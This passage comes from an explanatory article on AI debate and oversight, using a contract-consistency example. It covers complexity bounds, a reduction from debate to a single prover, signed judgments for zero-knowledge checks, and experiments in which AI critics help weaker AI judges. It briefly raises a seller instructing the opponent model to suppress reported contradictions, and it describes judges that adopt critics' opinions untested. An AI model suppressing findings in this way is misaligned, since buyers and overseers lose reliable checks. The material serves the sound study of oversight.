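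For "no pair conflicts" and a 5% chance of error, this is 90% of 1,999,000, or about 1.8 million questions. To see why so many are needed, suppose the opponent and the judge examine only a million pairs from a consistent contract, chosen however they like. The average pair has about a 50% chance of being examined, so at least one pair has that chance or less. If someone rewrote the contract so that only that pair conflicted, the opponent and the judge would miss the conflict at least about half the time.

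The earlier result that a judge needs to read only about 24 bits is still true, because it counts only the judge's reading and puts no limit on the opponent's. The judge rules on one line of the 1,999,000-line list, but the opponent has to check the others.

Real opponents can avoid the lower bound because clauses aren't black boxes. The clerk who sorts 2,000 fact numbers learns the answer for every pair without asking about each one. In an ordinary contract, an opponent can reasonably skip most pairs that combine a clause about insurance with one about typefaces. CLASH's first stage works this way, and it discarded some of the planted contradictions. Skipping pairs this way saves the opponent a lot of work, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the contradictory pair will be among those checked.

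Li and colleagues think future protocols will have to relax the assumption that human judgment is a black box. Classical interactive proofs avoid a black-box assumption by using the code of the computation they check. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that a protocol could read the "code" of human judgment in the same way, but they leave open that some other kind of access might help.

### A judge who runs the opponent

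If the opponent follows a fixed procedure, the judge might run that procedure itself. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that this turns a debate into a proof system with one prover. The new verifier runs the honest opponent and the original judge internally, and exchanges messages with the claimant on the opponent's behalf. If the claim is true, an honest claimant still convinces the verifier, because it could convince the judge against any opponent. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects it as often as the judge did in the original debate, because it uses the same opponent.

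The result applies only if the honest opponent runs in polynomial time, so it doesn't cover an opponent that finds flaws by an infeasible calculation. The verifier also has to do both the opponent's work and the judge's. For the contract, it might have to compare nearly two million pairs before ruling on one. So the result doesn't provide the short check with one prover that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed to be impossible in general.

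If the buyer of a company's contract-checking service worries that the seller told the opponent not to report contradictions, the buyer could run a separate copy of the opponent. This wouldn't reveal contradictions that the opponent can't find.

Chiesa and colleagues studied debate mainly to find out whether someone can prove a claim about confidential data without revealing the data. They show that neither a single prover nor a debate can do this in general when the check relies on outside judgments. It becomes possible if whoever makes the judgments digitally signs each one. Their method also makes the check short, without needing an honest opponent or a claim that tolerates errors.

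For the contract, a trusted lawyer would judge all 1,999,000 pairs and sign each answer. The claimant could then give every later buyer a short proof that it holds a signed "compatible" for every pair. The proof would convince buyers only if they trusted the lawyer and the claimant lacked the computing power to forge signatures, so it isn't a certificate in the strict sense used here. The lawyer would still have to judge every pair, but only once.

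### Critics that may agree

In the earlier experiments with stories, one debater always defended a wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues tested a setup closer to the contract debate, in which the opponent may find nothing to object to. A strong model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A critic then said whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The judge could always see the whole problem and the proposed answer.

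They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying right answers and for identifying wrong ones. Debate helped in three of the five model pairings. The last two columns show, for a sample of transcripts, how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
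|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was not meaningfully better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because both conditions were present or both were absent in each of the five pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis.

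Most of the improvement was in recognising wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the F1 score rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong answers and by 4 to 7 points for right ones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a critic to find flaws, but the improvement may have come from disagreement alone. Judges who hear only the proposer tend to agree with it, so any dissenting voice might make them more suspicious and improve their verdicts.

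The evidence suggests that a greater tendency to reject answers doesn't fully explain the effect. When the Qwen3.5-35B judge saw the critic's first opinion as well as the answer, it accepted wrong answers 35 points less often but right answers slightly more often. The Gemini judge changed in a similar way. If the opinion had only made these judges more likely to reject any answer, they would have accepted fewer right answers too. Opus 4.5, however, had been rejecting too many right answers to begin with. After seeing the critic's opinion, it accepted right answers 33 points more often and wrong ones 9 points more often, so that pairing gained mainly by accepting more right answers. This can also improve its F1 score for wrong answers, because fewer of the answers it rejects are right.

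The gain was also smaller when the judge did better alone. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the 14-point gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points. With the original prompt and a judge as strong as the debaters, it was 3.3 points. In both cases, the score with a critic hardly changed, and the gain shrank because the judge's score without a critic was much higher.

The critic's first statement produced the whole gain and further rounds of argument didn't help, much as the opponent in the contract debate needs only one move. In the successful pairings, judges who had seen the critic's opinion scored within three points of the critic. The critics' own mistakes were mostly accepting wrong answers rather than inventing objections. If critics of contracts behave similarly, the usual failure will be that the critic overlooks a contradiction and the judge then misses it too.

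None of these tasks involved a long document. A programming problem or a grid puzzle fits into one prompt, so the critic had to judge an answer but didn't have to search thousands of clauses for two that conflict. The tasks also had answers that a program could mark, whereas lawyers may disagree about whether two clauses conflict. Elasky and colleagues suggest that critics might help with writing whose sections are inconsistent with one another, but they didn't test this. Before using a critic, they advise measuring on the same kind of material whether the critic judges better than the judge does alone.
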